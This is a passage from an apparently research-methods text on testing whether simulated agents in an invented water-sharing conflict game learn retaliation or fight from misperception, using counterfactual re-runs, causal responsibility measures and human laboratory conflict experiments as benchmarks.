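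The experimenter can switch exploration off, so that the frozen agents always take the action they rate highest, and start them from every possible situation or a wide sample. If the fights disappear, random moves were triggering them. The agents may still tend to retaliate, because two grim-trigger players that start peacefully will stay peaceful until something disturbs them. If the fighting continues, it is part of the learned policies.

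The experimenter can force a single deviation by replacing one of Ana's moves with a hostile one, letting both policies continue, and comparing the result with an undisturbed copy of the same game. If Ben's behaviour doesn't change, he has not learned to retaliate against that move. A brief response followed by peace suggests a forgiving strategy like win-stay, lose-shift, while defection for the rest of the game suggests grim trigger.

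The test also needs a friendly deviation for comparison. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the rival cut its price after a forced price cut in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, but also after a forced price rise in 960. In the well game, the experimenter could force Ana to cut Ben's pipe in one copy, fit the valve in another and remove it in a third. If Ben attacks in all three, he may be reacting to an unfamiliar situation. Agents rarely visit such situations late in training, so their policies there may be little better than random. If he attacks after she fits the valve but not after she removes it, he has learned to attack in response to firmness.

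A return to peace after the disturbance is weak evidence of a punishment strategy. In the pricing game, trained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 99% of trials, but pairs with random policies also did so in 70%.

The experimenter should also find out whether retaliation makes attacking unprofitable. The one-period price cut lost money in 92% of the trained pairs. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each agent's most profitable plan against its frozen partner, and these plans raised profits by an average of 17.5%. The agents had never tried them. So in the crossed design, a greedy Ben who leaves a firm Ana alone may not have been deterred. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes a test that also works when an exact calculation is impractical, in which one agent's strategy stays fixed while the other learns to exploit it. If Ben then finds a profitable attack, the earlier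 peace depended on his not having found it.

One test is to pair agents from separate training runs. If Ben also retaliates against an Ana from another run, he brings that tendency to new partners. If he retaliates only against his training partner, the retaliation may be a habit of that pair. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen pricing agents with agents they had not trained with, their average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

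New conflict between agents that did not train together is harder to interpret because their strategies may be incompatible. For example, one agent may use win-stay, lose-shift and the other grim trigger, each having cooperated in training with a partner that used the same strategy as itself. If the two are then paired and one defects by mistake, the grim-trigger agent keeps defecting while the other alternates between defecting and cooperating.

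The experimenter **varies the learning rate**, retraining the agents with it halved and doubled and giving slower learners proportionally more steps. In the model Goll and colleagues use, the expected change at each step is proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate should roughly double the length of a cycle. Conflict that slows in this way comes from learning. If frozen agents fight equally often at every learning rate, the payoffs or the information available to them are more likely causes.

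If the conflict rate does change, training may be selecting among several stable outcomes. The experimenter should then report the effect of Ana's posture separately at each learning rate and check that its sign stays the same. Varying the starting estimates is also worthwhile, because Meylahn and Schäfer found that at low learning and exploration rates, 200 million rounds were sometimes too few to erase the influence of those estimates.

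**The experimenter pairs the frozen Ben with a partner that cannot retaliate**, a scripted Ana who looks the same but never attacks or resists. If a long feud shrinks to a single attack, mutual retaliation was keeping it going. If Ben attacks just as often, something else is driving him, such as greed or habit.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their pricing agents with a scripted rival that kept its price high until it was undercut and then punished forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it. The agents also priced low on average against a rival that charged the monopoly price whatever they did, so there was little sign that they had learned to treat punishing and harmless rivals differently.

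### When the checks hide real retaliation

Strict checks can also lead an experimenter to dismiss a tendency to retaliate that the agents have learned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 914 of their 1,024 pairs, every possible starting situation led to the same final pattern of prices. They argue that the return to high prices after a forced cut is therefore not evidence of why the rival responded.

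But two win-stay, lose-shift players also return to cooperation from every starting situation, and their punishment can deter defection. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, a player who defects against this strategy gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in the next round, a discounted loss of 1.8. Deviating for more rounds doesn't beat cooperating either. The profitable deviation plans that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found are therefore stronger evidence against deterrence than the return to the same outcome from every starting situation. They acknowledge that a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the expected path, so a response to friendly deviations doesn't rule out punishment.

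Their conclusion also covers only one simple algorithm in one pricing game. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learned collusive strategies that were best responses to each other. It also explains why heavy exploration can prevent agents from learning such strategies. A rival that sets prices at random doesn't punish undercutting, so an agent that trains against it has no reason to avoid undercutting. Similarly, if Ben trained mainly with an Ana who behaved randomly, he would have little chance to learn that she resists attacks.

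Some Q-learning agents seem to learn punishment. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful pricing algorithms learned a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an algorithm that punishes deviations and then forgives them.

Cross-pairing can hide a disposition because a stranger may never create the situation that triggers it. The experimenter can check for this by forcing the pair into situations that were common in Ben's training. Freezing the agents creates a different problem if they will keep learning after deployment. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired their agents with learning switched on, the profit gain from collusion fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered. A feud that exists only while agents are learning would not be a spiral failure, but it could still do damage.

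The experimenter can test the checks on agents whose behaviour is already known. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing strategies by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, in the same table format that their learning agents used. A Ben built this way would retaliate by design, so a check that classified his retaliation as an artefact would be too strict. The memoryless agents from the worked run cannot respond to each other's moves, so a check that classified their moves as deliberate retaliation would be too lenient.

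## Finding the cause of a single conflict by re-running it

In the invented crossed design, an estimated 70% of the conflict between a firm Ana and a security-seeking Ben came from misreading her aims. That figure describes all the fights in the cell together, so it can't show whether misreading caused any particular one. An experimenter can't establish the cause just by reading the record of a fight either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that a label based only on a finished record cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. Language models are also poor at identifying causes from records. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a benchmark on which the best accuracy at picking out the step that caused a failure is about 14%.

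With software agents, the experimenter can return the game to a moment before the fight, change one thing and let it run again:

1. Find the first hostile act, using the definition of an attack in the experiment's plan.
2. Restore the game and both agents to a point before that act.
3. Run the game from there many times without changing anything.
4. Do the same with Ana's true type disclosed to Ben, and again with her true resolve disclosed instead.
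5. If an error came before the attack, add a branch without the error.

The unchanged branch is necessary because agents act partly at random, so the fight might not have happened again anyway.

If the error was that Ben misheard something, the experimenter can remove it by showing him what really happened. If Ana's spade slipped and broke his pipe, the experimenter should restore the game to before the slip and prevent it, so that the pipe stays whole. Deleting the slip from Ben's record would leave him with a broken pipe and no explanation.

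### Restoring the whole state

A saved game has to include the state of the well and pipes, each agent's memory (for a language model, all the text it had received), and the position of the program's random-number generator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that the generator is easy to overlook. They saved 24 states of a task in which software tools fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed script. Five copies restored from the same file, with the same seed, always matched one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the file did not record the generator's position. Saving that position made every restored run match the original. The final score never differed, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

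The experimenter should replay the original fight exactly, as a test, before changing anything. Each later re-run needs fresh random numbers, because otherwise the unchanged branch would repeat the same fight.

Exact replay may be impossible with a language model that a company runs on its own servers. Shah says answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the arithmetic depends on how many requests the server handles together. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such service, none of the four answers they could compare matched, whereas all 34 matched on a server they controlled. An experimenter who must use a hosted model can still send it the saved text many times and compare the branches' conflict rates, but should also report how often the unchanged branch reproduces Ben's original move.

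### Where to branch

The first hostile act is often too late a place to start. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that wrongly issues a refund, having decided to do so one step earlier. Suppose Ana fits her valve at step 25, Ben picks up a saw at step 31 and he cuts her pipe at step 40. With 20 re-runs from each starting point, the number that end in conflict might be:

| Restored to | Nothing changed | Ana's type disclosed |
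|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Step 30 | 18 | 5 |
| Step 39 | 20 | 19 |

Step 30 is the best of the three starting points, because Ben has seen the valve but has not yet acted on it. At step 39 he is already committed, so disclosure looks useless. At step 10 most unchanged re-runs stay peaceful, so we learn more from them about how these two agents usually get on than about this fight.

Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which making the decision again still changes the outcome. Re-running from an early step also makes every later decision again, so the early step can look important even if only the later decisions mattered.

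*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the opposite convention and takes the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. This suits debugging, where an early repair saves the most work, but the latest effective step is closer to the belief that Ben acted on. The experimenter should choose the step with one set of re-runs and measure the effect of disclosure with another, because picking the step with the largest effect and measuring it on the same re-runs would exaggerate that effect.

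### A fight caused by misplaced fear

Ben is security-seeking, Ana is peaceful, and no error came before the attack. In the re-runs from step 30, conflict recurs in 18 of 20 when nothing changes, 5 of 20 when Ben learns Ana's type, and 17 of 20 when he learns her resolve. Disclosing her type therefore reduces conflict by 65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 23. Disclosing her resolve reduces it by 5 points, plus or minus 20, which could easily be chance.

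This points to a spiral failure, but Ben might have distrusted Ana before she fitted the valve. To check, the experimenter can restore the game to step 24 and stop her from fitting it. If conflict becomes rare, the valve provoked him. If it stays common, the fight came from mistrust between peaceful agents but was not a spiral failure.

The experimenter may also want to know how likely it is that disclosure would have prevented this particular fight. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both occurred. Here the cause is Ben's ignorance of Ana's type.

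Even exact conflict rates would only narrow this probability to a range. In an example with 20 sets of random numbers, each set is used for one re-run with disclosure and one without. Eighteen sets lead to a fight without disclosure, and 5 lead to a fight with disclosure. If those 5 are all among the 18, disclosure prevents 13 of the 18 fights, or 72%. If 2 of the 5 would have been peaceful without disclosure, it prevents 15 of the 18, or 83%. Tian and Pearl's formulas give these limits. For disclosing Ana's resolve, the limits are 6% and 17%.

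Even when both branches reuse the same random numbers, the answer can depend on a trivial detail of the code, such as the order in which it lists the actions. Suppose Ben makes a single decision, attacking with probability 0.9 without disclosure and 0.25 with it, and the program draws a number between 0 and 1 to choose. If "attack" comes first in the list in both branches, he attacks when the number is below 0.9 without disclosure and below 0.25 with it, so disclosure prevents 72% of the attacks he would otherwise make. If "attack" instead comes last in the disclosure branch only, he attacks there when the number is above 0.75, and disclosure prevents 83%. Both programs give the same probability of attack in each branch. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, warn of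 the general problem that several causal models can fit the same agents but give different answers about what would have happened.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, show how to get a single figure. If the agents' choices are truly random and no hidden factor affects them, the probability of necessity is the share of disclosed re-runs without conflict, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. It is safer to report the range and mention this figure with its assumption.

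Twenty re-runs also leave a lot of sampling error. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a party responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. If nothing else distorts the comparison, more than doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. In the example, withholding Ana's type multiplies the risk of conflict by 3.6, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 7.8. If the rates stayed the same, the experimenter would need about 40 re-runs per branch to exclude a ratio of 2.

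### When both disclosures prevent conflict, or neither does

Some fights involve two mistakes. Consider the Ben who is both greedy and afraid, whom Ana's valve failed to deter in the earlier illustration. The experimenter needs an extra branch that discloses both facts, because fights with different causes can otherwise produce the same counts. These are again invented, out of 20:

| Branch | Both mistakes needed | Either mistake enough | Neither mistake responsible |
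|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ana's type disclosed | 4 | 17 | 17 |
| Ana's resolve disclosed | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Both disclosed | 2 | 3 | 17 |

If Ben holds the same beliefs as in that illustration (attributed hostility of 0.4 and perceived resolve of 0.6), he expects to lose 4 by waiting and only 2 by attacking, so he attacks. Correcting either mistake would stop him. If he learns that Ana is peaceful, he expects to lose nothing by waiting. If he learns instead that she will resist, he expects to lose 6 by attacking. The experimenter should report this as a mixed conflict that required both unfounded fear and an underestimate of Ana's resolve. Calling it "half spiral, half deterrence failure" would wrongly suggest that each mistake caused only part of the conflict.

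If attributed hostility is 0.7 and perceived resolve is 0.1, either mistake is enough to make Ben attack. He still attacks if he learns only that Ana is peaceful, because he thinks she is weak, and he still attacks if he learns only that she will resist, because he thinks she is about to attack him. He stops only if he learns both facts. The fight is *overdetermined*, meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. Under the simple "but-for" test, a factor counts as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Neither mistake passes this test on its own, so an experimenter who ran only the single disclosures would wrongly conclude that beliefs did not matter.

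If conflict continues when Ben knows both facts, the experimenter should report that neither mistake explains it and look for another cause, such as envy, a real conflict of interest or a habit from training.

The experimenter should publish the count for every branch, because dividing the credit between causes can make two different situations look almost identical. Shah divides it using the *Shapley value*, which averages how much each cause adds over every order in which one could introduce them. Disclosing Ana's type would get credit for preventing 7.5 fights and disclosing her resolve for 8.5 when both mistakes are needed. When either mistake is enough, the figures would be 8 and 7.

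A disclosure can also prevent one attack and allow a different one. Ben, who is both greedy and frightened, might put down his saw when told at step 30 that Ana is peaceful, then decide at step 60 that she is too soft to fight back and attack her. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes *preemption*, the general pattern in which two routes could each have produced an outcome but one operates and blocks the other. A count of fights at the end of the game would show no effect of disclosure. Recording when each attack occurs and branching again before the later one would reveal the second cause.

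### Disclosures that change more than one belief

Before reporting a mixed conflict, the experimenter should check that each disclosure changed only the belief it was meant to change. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) notes that calling an imaginary country a democracy also changes people's beliefs about where it is. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) reports a similar problem with language models, where varying one detail of a prompt shifted other things that should have stayed constant.

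A security-seeking Ben who learns that Ana "will fight back if attacked" may infer that she will not fight otherwise. The disclosure about her resolve would then calm him by making her seem less hostile, and a plain spiral failure would look mixed. Measuring how hostile and how resolved a copy of Ben thinks Ana is, just after each disclosure, would expose this. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model how the experiment works. Here, that could mean telling Ben that the experimenter assigned Ana's aims and her resolve separately and chose at random which one to reveal. They caution against the more obvious remedy of specifying every other detail, because the model may then give those details unnatural weight.

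### Dividing responsibility between the agents

The same re-runs can show how much each agent's actions contributed to the fight. If the fight does not happen when Ana does not fit the valve, then fitting it was a but-for cause of the fight, as was Ben's decision to attack, but this does not make Ana the aggressor.

The but-for test also gives strange results when agents respond to each other. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, an assassin poisons a victim's water, and would have done so a step later if the water were still clean. Preventing only the first poisoning would not save the victim. Under the test, the cause is therefore the poisoning together with the assassin's later decision not to poison the water again. They reject the second part because the assassin made that decision only after poisoning the water. In their definition, an action can be part of the cause only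 if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the altered run. Ben's attack at step 60 is a similar case because it responds to a history that did not occur in the original game.

In another example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine, and an assassin sees the choice and poisons the other drink. The victim would die whichever drink the bodyguard chose. A widely used definition of causation still counts the choice of water as a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. Similarly, if Ben would attack Ana whether or not she had a valve, it would be wrong to blame her posture because a different one would have stopped the particular attack he chose.

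In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a numerical measure of responsibility. Each winning voter has a responsibility of 1 when the vote is 6–5 and 1/6 when it is 11–0, because five other votes would have to change before that voter's became decisive. By the same reasoning, each of Ben's mistakes has a responsibility of 1 if both were needed to cause the fight and 1/2 if either was enough.

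Responsibility scores for whole agents depend heavily on the formula. Triantafyllou and colleagues analysed a card game in which two software agents bid as a team. In one five-round game that ended in a draw, they found 19 combinations of a cause and the circumstances that made it decisive. Most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the formula took more of this information into account. They also object that Chockler and Halpern's measure halves an assassin's responsibility if he would have tried again, and their version removes this reduction. Likewise, if Ben would have attacked later anyway, that should not reduce his responsibility.

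An action can also affect an outcome through the later actions of several agents. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed case, they estimated that a different treatment at step 10 would have succeeded with 82% probability. They attributed about 46% of this effect to how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. A similar analysis of Ana's slip could separate the harm caused by the lost water from the harm caused by Ben's reaction.

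None of these scores measures whether Ana acted unreasonably. Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure for that, *blame*, which averages an agent's responsibility over the situations it thought possible. If Ana believed that nine in ten Bens were greedy, she would bear little blame for fitting the valve, even in the game where it frightened a peaceful Ben.

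## What human laboratory experiments offer as templates and benchmarks

Psychologists and economists have long had people threaten and attack each other in laboratory games. None of the best-known experiments crosses the opponent's type with the defender's posture, but several include a component that experimenters can copy. They also give some idea of how often people attack out of fear.

### A gate across a shared road

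In *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960), the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss had pairs of women run two imaginary trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. On each of 20 trips, a player earned 60 cents minus a cent for every second the trip took. The quickest route included a one-lane stretch that the two companies drove in opposite directions. Each player also had a private route, but it was so long that using it always lost money. The best plan was to take turns on the one-lane stretch.

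In some pairs, one or both players controlled a gate that could close the short road to the other. The average joint earnings over the 20 trips were:

| Who had a gate | Joint earnings |
|---|---|
| Neither player | $2.03 |
| One player | −$4.06 |
| Both players | −$8.75 |

The player with the only gate lost less than her partner, but she still did worse than players in pairs without gates.

Later researchers criticised the experiment for using imaginary money, and when Philip Gallo ran a version with real money a few years later, players cooperated much more. Critics such as Harold Kelley also objected that the gate mixed a threat with the harm it threatened. A closed gate cost the other player money at once, so the losses are not evidence that anyone misread a defensive move. Both players also had the same motive, to get through first. The random assignment of the means to threaten remains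 useful. In the well game, an experimenter can also separate fitting the valve from closing it.

### Striking first out of fear

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game in which nobody profits from attacking. Two strangers each receive 1,500 yen and have a minute to decide whether to press a button. If neither presses it, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, makes the other player lose 1,000 yen and disables that player's button.

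A player might press the button out of fear of being attacked, or out of spite, to end up richer than the other player. To separate these motives, Simunovic and colleagues added a condition in which only one player had a working button. Half of the players pressed it when both could, but only 1 of 26 did when the partner couldn't. Fear of being attacked therefore explains nearly all the attacks.

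In the terms used earlier, greed in this game is −100 yen. If two players who both strike are equally likely to be first, each expects 950 yen from joining the race and 500 from waiting, so fear is 450. Striking then pays once a player thinks the partner more than 100/550, or 18%, likely to strike. The same calculation for later versions gives different thresholds:

| Version | Nobody strikes | Strikes first | Is struck | Striking pays above | Players who struck |
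|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first study | ¥1,500 | ¥1,400 | ¥500 | 18% | 50% |
| 2013, second study | ¥1,500 | ¥1,400 | ¥500 | 18% | 30% |
| 2016, one against one | ¥500 | ¥400 | ¥100 | 40% | About 40% |
| 2017 | ¥1,000 | ¥900 | ¥500 | 33% | 19% |

Simunovic writes in her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, that players had no reasonable expectation of an attack because neither had an incentive to strike. Yet in both 2013 studies, a player who correctly guessed how often others would strike would have earned more by striking too, so the players' fear was self-fulfilling but not mistaken. In the 2017 version, waiting earned more at the actual strike rate, so players who struck either overestimated the danger or cared about more than the money.

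*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports an experiment in which 176 Japanese students, grouped by their taste in paintings, struck members of their own group and the other group equally often. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who struck rated their worry about the partner striking first at 5.5 on average, compared with 3.7 for the rest. Of the 34 who struck, 17 said they would have been more satisfied with mutual restraint, 12 were indifferent, and 5 preferred a successful strike. Spite was rare, though the motives of the 12 indifferent students are unclear.

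The experiment also recorded button presses for the first ten seconds even if the partner had already attacked, which revealed what the slower players meant to do. Experiments with software agents should do the same. If Ana attacks at step 40 and Ben was about to attack at step 41, a record of only completed attacks would make Ben look peaceful.

*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) reports a version with 399 students, in which individuals and groups of three played each other. The researchers expected players to strike more often when facing a group, because people tend to think groups are more aggressive. But individuals struck about as often against a group as against another individual. Groups facing a single person struck most often, at about twice that rate. Mifune and colleagues suggest that these groups may have felt more exposed,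 because a single person could cost the group 1,200 yen in total but had only 400 to lose. Alternatively, the groups may have assumed that a lone opponent would be frightened enough to strike. The researchers did not ask players what they expected, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

*War or Peace?* (2017), a study of American, Chinese and Japanese students, did ask, and it also gave attackers a way to protect themselves without doing much harm. After the main game, anyone who had pressed the red button could switch to a blue one, which cost both players the same small amount. Switching suggested a defensive motive, and staying with the red button suggested an offensive one. Most strikes were defensive. Chinese and Japanese students also struck foreigners more often than compatriots. Raw strike rates are harder to compare across the three countries because the payoffs differed.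 By the calculation above, the threshold beyond which striking paid was 25% for Americans, 20% for Chinese players and 18% for Japanese players.

An experimenter could give Ben a similar option, such as a lock that stops either farmer from reaching the other's pipe. If Ben attacks even though the lock costs the same, fear is unlikely to be his only motive.

Like the pure stag hunt, the strike game can't test whether disarmament tempts attackers, because no player gains from attacking. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* proposes using the game to study whether Japan's constitutional limits on military force promote peace or tempt enemies. Players almost never strike partners who have no button, but that doesn't show that disarmament would keep the peace when an attacker stands to gain. The game also has no defensive move that could be misread, because the only way to protect oneself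 is to attack.

### Arming before striking

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) separated arming from attacking in *Arms Races and Conflict*. They recruited 228 students in Australia and paired them for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, players earned money from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. In any round, a player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all earlier lottery earnings and 90% of future ones, and could never strike back. A strike ruined both players if they had equal numbers of rockets, and only the striker if the striker had fewer.

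In the basic condition, players could see each other's stocks. A second condition hid them. A third gave one player a head start of half a rocket, so stocks could never be equal. A fourth let players bargain to share AU$7 in each round, but the bargaining ended if anyone struck.

| Condition | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Visible stocks | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
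| Hidden stocks | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| Head start | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Head start and bargaining | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

Hiding the stocks lowered the strike rate by 34 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 21. When stocks were visible, 17 pairs became unequal, and in 13 of these the better-armed player struck. When stocks were hidden, 16 pairs became unequal without either player knowing it, and all 16 stayed peaceful. The three strikes in that condition ruined both players, and one of the strikers said afterwards that striking had been a mistake.

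Abbink and colleagues interpret this as stronger deterrence, because a player who can't see the other's rockets can't be sure of winning. Players doubted only each other's strength, not their resolve as in the well game, because a well-armed victim retaliated automatically. Most strikers probably acted out of fear. A striker gained nothing from the victim, and players who cared only about money and expected the same of others would neither arm nor strike. Some strikers may have wanted to stop paying for rockets, since with two rounds of purchases left, a strike costing AU$1.50 could save AU$2. The result therefore shows that uncertainty can restrain frightened attackers, but leaves open whether it would restrain greedy ones.

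The head-start condition produced cases that resemble both failures. In nine pairs, the stronger player struck in the first round. In eight others the stronger player struck later, and in five of those the weaker player had bought at least one rocket beforehand, as if arming had provoked the attack. In the remaining four, the stronger player neither armed nor struck in the first round, and the weaker one overtook it and attacked, as if restraint had encouraged the attack. We can't classify any of these conflicts, because players chose for themselves whether to arm and the experiment measured neither their motives nor their beliefs. With software agents, an experimenter could have the weaker player buy a rocket in a randomly chosen half of the games and see whether it was attacked more often in those games.

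### Hidden types and paid guesses

The experiment by Yoder and Haynes comes closest to a test for spiral failures, because it assigned people's types at random and measured their beliefs. It collected 8,046 observations from 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games. In each game, a player met a randomly chosen partner and went through the following steps:

1. The player learned their own type, the probability that the partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds), and the stakes of the first round, which were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those of the second.
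2. Both players chose at the same moment whether to cooperate, then saw each other's choice.
3. Each guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if right, and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%.
4. Both chose again, this time for up to $1 each.

The guess and the confidence together give a probability. A player who guessed "hostile" with 80% confidence put the chance of a benign partner at 20%.

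The game had 18 versions, combining three levels of trust with six levels of stakes. Kydd's model of reassurance predicts that benign players will cooperate in the first round in 17 of them, and that two benign players will always cooperate in the second round in 14. People cooperated much less than this. Across all levels of trust, second-round cooperation among benign pairs peaked at just over 40%, at stakes of 0.6. At the highest level of trust, it peaked at 54%, at stakes of 1. At the lowest level, 60% to 80% of benign pairs ended in conflict even at the intermediate stakes (0.4 to 1), where reassurance should work best.

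The direction of the effects did match the model, with benign pairs cooperating most at intermediate stakes. When the first-round stakes were 0.2, under 60% of cooperative opening moves came from benign players, compared with nearly 85% when the stakes were 2. Observers' trust also rose more after a cooperative opening move when the stakes were higher. But low initial trust clearly made cooperation rarer, whereas Kydd had argued that peaceful states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first.

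Yoder and Haynes arrived at the rate of 60% to 80% by counting a pair as in conflict unless both players cooperated in the second round. If each player cooperated independently with probability q, both would cooperate with probability q². The 20% to 40% of pairs that avoided conflict would then correspond to individual cooperation rates of about 45% to 63%. Choices within a pair were not independent, since both players had seen the first round, but the calculation shows how counting pairs can make people look more hostile than they are.

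There were also few pairs of two benign players, only one in nine at the lowest level of trust. If all 18 versions were equally common, each level of stakes had about 25 of these pairs. A rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, without accounting for the same people playing about 25 games each.

Yoder and Haynes attribute much of the conflict to pessimism. At high trust and stakes of 0.6, for example, cooperating in the first round was worth $0.91 on average and defecting only $0.65. Where cooperation was the better choice, benign players who defected anyway raised their trust by 19 percentage points after seeing their partner cooperate, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated. Behaviour did not change noticeably during a session, which counts against the idea that players were merely confused at first.

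Another explanation is that some players thought their partner was benign but expected the partner to defect out of fear. Players' guesses about their partner's type don't show whether they expected this, so an experimenter who borrows the design should also ask them to predict the partner's next move.

The design can't produce deterrence failures. A hostile player in the final round earns more by defecting whatever its partner does, so a show of resolve can't deter it. The design also lacks a separate defensive move, because a benign player can protect itself only by defecting, which hurts a cooperative partner. The closest thing to a defensive move being misread as hostile is a benign player defecting out of fear in the first round. To look for spirals, an experimenter could examine how often players took such a defection to mean that their partner was hostile, and whether they defected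 in return.

### Imagining the other side's view

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports a survey experiment with members of the public in China and the United States. Respondents in both countries showed patterns of thinking consistent with the security dilemma, more strongly in China. Asking people to see the situation from the other side's perspective, which seems an obvious remedy if spirals come from misreading, changed the policies they preferred, but often towards escalation.

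This makes sense if perspective-taking is only a guess about the other side. An American who tries to see Beijing's view may imagine a frightened government or an ambitious one, and either could seem likely to attack. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for US policymakers, likewise questions empathy as a cure for misperception. A disclosure condition differs because it tells Ben the truth about Ana. Telling a language model to "consider Ana's point of view" would be a separate treatment, and the experimenter should measure how much hostility the model attributes to Ana afterwards instead of assuming that it has fallen.

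*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* reports that other reminders also did little to ease Americans' and Chinese people's perceptions of threat. The researchers prompted them to think about trade, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or the fact that each side fears the other.

In surveys in both countries, *The Damocles Delusion* also asked people to imagine leading a strong or a weak country whose neighbour was acquiring new weapons. Those who imagined leading the strong country found the neighbour more threatening. An experimenter who makes Ben stronger to tempt him may therefore also make him more suspicious, and should measure both beliefs again after the change.

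Time pressure may make people more likely to stand firm. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, in *Shooting from the Hip*, found support for the idea that intuitive thinking leads people towards retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought leads them towards diplomacy. One of their four studies put people under time pressure. Most versions of the strike game gave players a minute or less to act, so time pressure, as well as the payoffs, may have led to some of the attacks. But the 2016 version gave players five minutes to decide beforehand, and about 40% of individuals facing each other still struck.

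### What no human experiment has combined

The table compares the laboratory games with the requirements of a crossed design. It leaves out the surveys about China and the United States, because no experimenter can assign a type to a real government.

| Experiment | Varied the opponent's type | Varied the defender's posture | Varied visibility | Measured belief as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
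| Trucking game | No | Assigned the gates, but not their use | No | No |
| Strike game and follow-ups | No | Removed one player's button | No | Expected strike rate, in *War or Peace?* |
| Abbink and colleagues | No | Gave some players a head start, but players chose whether to arm | Yes, of weapons | No |
| Yoder and Haynes | Yes | No | No | Yes, of the partner's type |

The noisy repeated games described earlier add visible intentions but give all players in a game the same payoffs. None of these experiments includes a greedy opponent whom resistance would deter, and none measures perceived resolve. Players are also never told a particular partner's true motives, so the experiments cannot show how much conflict correct beliefs would have prevented.

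The missing experiment seems feasible with people. If each payoff point in the well game were worth 100 yen and players started with 1,000 yen, a security-seeking player would end up with 700 yen after striking first and nothing after waiting and being attacked. A greedy player would end up with 1,400 yen after an unopposed strike and 400 yen after a resisted one.

Posture is harder to arrange. If opponents know that the experimenter ordered a defender to arm, they learn nothing from the weapons, and hiding the order would mean deceiving participants, which many economists object to. One solution is to let a large group of defenders with mixed motives choose whether to arm, and then match them with opponents at random, as with the pool of trained defenders described earlier. The experimenter can then truthfully tell opponents that they are facing a real person who chose whether to arm. At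 100 opponents per cell, the main analysis would need 400 encounters with peaceful defenders who resist attack, in addition to the encounters with other defenders.

### Comparing agents with people

The most useful benchmarks are differences in behavior between conditions. People almost stopped striking when their partner had no button, struck less when they could not see the other's rockets, and reassured each other best at intermediate stakes. If an agent strikes a partner without a button just as often as one with a button, it is not acting out of fear of that partner, whatever its overall attack rate. This comparison is informative even if the agent otherwise behaves nothing like a person.

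The rates are poor targets because they change with small details. In the strike game they ranged from 19% to 50% between individuals, and the thresholds calculated above do not explain the range, since the version with the highest threshold did not have the fewest attacks. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example. In its game, a rising player and a declining one share a sum of money over 21 periods, and either can challenge the equal division. The standard prediction is the same whether the sum grows, shrinks or stays constant, but people fought most when it was shrinking and least when it was growing. A human strike rate of, say, 40% is therefore of little use as a benchmark unless the agents face the same payoffs, time limit, information and wording.

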